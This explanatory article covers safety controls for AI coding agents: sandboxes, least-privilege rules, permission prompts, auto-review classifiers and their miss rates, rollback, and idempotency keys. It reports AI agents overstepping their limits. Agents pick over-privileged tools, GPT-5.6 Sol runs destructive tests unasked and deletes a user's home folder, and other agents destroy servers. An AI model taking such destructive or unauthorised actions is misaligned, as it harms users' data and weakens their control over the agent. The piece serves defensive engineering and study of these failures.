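OpenAI's Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a run can reach. By default, the commands have no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace, usually the project folder. In the cloud, Codex works in a container on OpenAI's machines. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp and Landlock on Linux. A forbidden write fails whatever the command's purpose and whichever program it started. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes these as limits that the user controls.

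With the defaults on, the machine-wide upgrade would fail, but so would downloading the packages the tests need. When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, users asked for a choice, partly because an agent may need packages they forgot to set up. They can now allow particular sites for each project. The maintainer could allow only the package index, or install the test packages beforehand and leave the network off. Leaving it off is safer, but somebody has to know in advance what the tests need.

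These limits do not prevent several side effects. The agent can still ruin files inside the workspace. The documentation server may keep running until someone stops the run's processes or deletes the container. The limits apply only to the agent's commands, so the agent's own software still sends code to the model's provider.

### Least privilege for each tool call

A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, though few tasks need everything it allows. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can hand to another agent. For example, a limit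 on arguments could let a calendar assistant cancel the meeting on 22 April but not the whole series.

Agents don't reliably choose the weaker tool when it would be enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that temporary failures of the weaker tool made this more common. Most researchers therefore enforce least privilege outside the model.

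*Progent* (2025) does this by wrapping the agent's tools and checking every call against a set of rules. For the date library, one rule could allow file writes inside the project folder and another could forbid installing packages for the whole machine. A rule can also specify what happens when it blocks a call. A language model can write rules for each request and revise them when a tool result shows that the agent needs something else.

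The protection depends on the quality of the rules, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that they are easy to get wrong. It also warns that a hostile instruction in a tool result might cause the automatic updates to loosen them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers writing the rules an unsolved problem, because an ordinary program has one stated function while a language model can perform many. Writing them is much like writing an authorization set for every task, except that a mistake now blocks useful work or allows damage.

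Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measured how far agents exceed what their tasks need. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. The run's score $\mathbf{z}_\tau$ is the highest value on each, and each task has a sufficient level $\mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}$. The excess is

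$$\Delta = \max(\mathbf{z}_\tau - \mathbf{z}_{\text{req}},\ \mathbf{0})$$

taken separately for each kind. (This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the reward gap.) With invented numbers, suppose the date-library task needs $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1)$ and a run with the machine-wide upgrade scores $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0.7)$. The excess is 0.7 for the wide area, 0.6 for lasting changes and zero for the rest.

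Tu and Tu penalized this excess while training the small model Qwen3.5-4B. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded within their limits rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share that succeeded but exceeded them fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, which Tu and Tu chose using some of the same tasks. On those tasks, the models from the other two succeeded within their limits about 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the chosen one. Tu and Tu conclude that such training adds to sandboxes and permission checks but doesn't replace them.

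### Confirmation before irreversible actions

The agent's software can ask the user to approve actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Codex asks only when an action would go beyond the sandbox.

Asking a person to approve only the actions that would leave the sandbox still produces many questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automatic reviewer rejected 7 of the 720, so a person answering every question would have had to spot about one bad request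 in a hundred.

People respond to permission prompts in ways that remove the protection. Some approve commands without understanding them, and others switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had set Codex to allow any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those interruptions therefore changed nothing, though the users weren't necessarily careless, since OpenAI's reviewer accepted 99% of the requests it saw.

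OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that judges each request to leave the sandbox based on the user's instructions and the likely harm. After a refusal, Codex often finds a safer way to continue, as it did in 4 of the 7 cases in the sample. Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented test cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. If it caught the same share in real work and all seven refusals were correct, slightly fewer than one harmful request per 10,000 actions would still get through.

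Anthropic has made a similar change. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in an auto mode where a second model reviews actions. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, while an outside test found a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. These rates depend heavily on which actions the testers choose.

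Asking people only about irreversible actions, and using fixed rules to identify those actions, makes better use of their attention. Li's study of duplicate writes found no sign that agents took more care when an action was irreversible. After an unclear error, they repeated an email or comment without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible write in 6.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

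### Snapshots, transactions and rollback

If an unwanted change gets through anyway, restoring a snapshot from before the run can reverse it, but this also erases every other change made since the snapshot. Suppose the agent upgrades the machine's packages at 9:05 and the maintainer edits the manual at 9:10. Restoring a snapshot from 9:00 undoes the upgrade but also loses the edit.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested this problem on changes that agents make to their own surrounding software, where the task was to undo one change and keep a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests because it also erases the later change. *EvoUndo* instead has a language model write a small recovery program for each change. This worked in 243 of 300 tests (81.0%) when the two changes affected different parts of the system, but in only 131 of 300 (43.7%) when they affected the same part. Running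 a recovery program took about 0.05 milliseconds, not counting the time to write it. If the developer knows exactly which values a change will affect, saving just those values is the better method.

If the agent is going to continue after a rollback, its conversation must be restored along with the files, because it still records the upgrade as done. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps some information about the abandoned attempt for the next one. According to Li, it treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays them from a log instead of making them again.

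A transaction keeps changes provisional until a check runs, then applies them all together if it passes or discards them all if it fails. The maintainer can get something similar for files by letting the agent work on a copy of the project and merging only the changes that pass review.

Neither method can recall a message that someone has read, but software can hold outgoing mail until the run has passed its checks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were rarer. A refund is only a partial reversal. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

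### Retrying a payment safely

A tool is idempotent if repeating a call has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. A payment service can make charges idempotent by accepting a request key, a label that identifies one intended payment.

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer 60 dollars for invoice 1042:

1. The agent sends the charge with the key "invoice-1042".
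2. The service charges the card and stores the key with the result, but its reply gets lost.
3. The request times out, and the agent sends it again with the same key.
4. The service recognizes the key, charges nothing and returns the stored result.

The customer pays 60 dollars. Without the key, the second request would have brought the total to 120. The key also helps if the first request was only slow, because whichever copy arrives first makes the charge and the other has no effect. But if the agent changes the key to "invoice-1042-retry", the service treats the request as a new payment. A reused key would also have prevented the duplicate payment request in AppWorld.

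An agent might instead look up whether the payment exists before it retries. Li proves that this can't always work. Compare a request that never arrived with one that is still on its way. Until the late request takes effect, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that completes the task in the first case has to send the request again, so it will do the same in the second. Let $T$ be the time within which it finishes in the first case, $\lambda$ the delay before a new payment shows up in a lookup, and $\delta$ the time the late request takes. The agent creates a duplicate whenever

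$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

If the service guaranteed that every request takes effect within time $B$, the agent could wait $B + \lambda$, look up the payment and then decide safely. Few services publish such a guarantee.

### Duplicate writes by model, software and tool design

Li's experiment compared the influence of the model, the software around it and the design of the tools. It covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The services sometimes lost replies, returned misleading errors or received the same request twice. Some models also ran in three widely used agent programs, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

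The answer depended on whether an immediate lookup could show what had happened. The table divides up the variation in duplicates that Li's statistical analysis could explain:

| Factor | A lookup can settle it | A lookup can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool design | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

In a separate comparison, the surrounding software accounted for 3% of the explained variation in the first column's cases and none in the second's. Better models therefore help when a reply is lost, but when a request is still on its way, the problem has to be fixed in the tool.

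To test that remedy, Li added request keys to every write that lacked protection against repetition. The agents nearly always used them, and duplicates fell sharply:

| Fault | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Batch only partly written | 25% | 0% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
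| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When a request was still on its way, retries with the original key produced no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from runs where the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Software around the model could prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each intended action and preventing the agent from changing it.

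Waiting worked well when delays were short and fixed. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting up to an hour before checking took 50 simulated minutes per run, and 84% of runs finished without a duplicate or missing write. With keys, 92% of runs finished without either, in under a minute.

Two common safeguards made results worse. Software that silently retried failed requests cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, because it repeated writes before the error reached the model. Another program announced that it would check before allowing a retry. With this program, duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71% for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model had sometimes referred unclear cases to a human, but now mostly relied on the program's check, which couldn't detect a request still on its way.

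When Li removed the instruction to perform every action exactly once, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%, so duplicates may be more common under ordinary instructions. The services were simulated, and the percentages depend on how often each fault occurs, but the proof about lookups also applies to real services.

### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the technology investor Matt Shumer was using Codex for a cleanup task the next day, running GPT-5.6 Sol in a highly autonomous mode. A sub-agent assigned to review work misread the home-directory variable and deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder before he stopped it. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had run destructive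 tests without being asked to. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost files but had a backup, according to the Chinese news report *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026).

OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called "a handful of reports". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July, Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly occurred when three things came together:

- Codex was in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review.
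- The model tried to change the variable $HOME in order to set up a temporary directory.
- It then deleted $HOME by mistake.

The variable normally holds the location of the user's home folder, where most personal files are. A program can point it to an empty temporary folder for a test and delete that folder afterwards. If the change hasn't taken effect where the deletion command runs, the command deletes the real home folder. This is one way the mistake could have happened, but Sottiaux's statement doesn't say exactly how it did.

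The explanation fits Shumer's loss well but doesn't obviously fit Lemos's, because a mistake about a home folder wouldn't lead an agent to run destructive tests on a production database. Lemos's case looks more like the overstepping that OpenAI's system card described before the release.

Sottiaux added that Codex shouldn't behave this way even in full access mode, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. OpenAI said it would change the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer users towards safer modes and add protections to the software. It also promised a detailed post-mortem within days, but it is unclear whether it published one. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand account from 20 August, says OpenAI had patched the fault and describes the fault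 as a cleanup of temporary folders that also deleted real files.

The ordinary limits would have affected the two main losses differently:

| Limit | Home folder | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| No network | No help | Blocks it if the database is on another machine |
| Writes only in the workspace | Blocks it, unless the workspace is the home folder | Little help with a remote database |
| Least privilege | Allows deletion only in a named temporary folder | Gives the agent a password for a test database only |
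| Confirmation | Helps if the prompt shows the real path and the user reads it | Helps if the prompt names the database |
| Backup or snapshot | Restores files up to the last copy | Restores data up to the last copy |

Vaughan found no reported deletion in a session that used the sandbox or approval prompts. This fits how the sandbox works, but it doesn't measure how much safer those sessions were, because nobody has published how many people used each mode. Accidents inside the workspace may also attract less attention than the loss of a whole home folder.

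Similar complaints have continued and aren't limited to OpenAI. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged loss with Claude Code, at a speed that leaves a person little chance to intervene. In November 2026, the user lasertiger reported more than $10,000 in losses with Codex and GPT-6 Sol in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. These are individual accounts, so they don't show which agent causes such losses more often.

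### Checking the sandbox and recording what it blocks

A sandbox protects only what its settings cover, and Anthropic's security-test incidents began with environments that were wrongly connected to the internet. Before a run, a developer should start a small test program under the agent's exact settings. The program should try to write a harmless file outside the workspace and contact an outside server the developer owns, and the developer should confirm that both attempts fail. The developer has to repeat the check whenever the settings change.

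A sandbox that works can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent tries to delete something outside its workspace in 2% of runs and the sandbox stops it every time. Comparing the files before and after each run will show no damage. If the developer takes this as evidence that the agent behaves well and gives it full access, those attempts will succeed.

Tu and Tu avoid this by recording what the agent attempted as well as what happened, so a blocked command still counts against it. In their tests on new kinds of task, the untrained model tried to use planted bait 79 times and to read forbidden data 52 times, while the trained model did neither.

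A log of blocked attempts misses actions an agent never tries because it lacks the tools for them. For instance, an agent without an email tool can't show whether it would write to the wrong customer. Before giving it one, a developer can connect the agent to a simulated mail server that accepts messages but delivers none, and count the messages nobody asked for.
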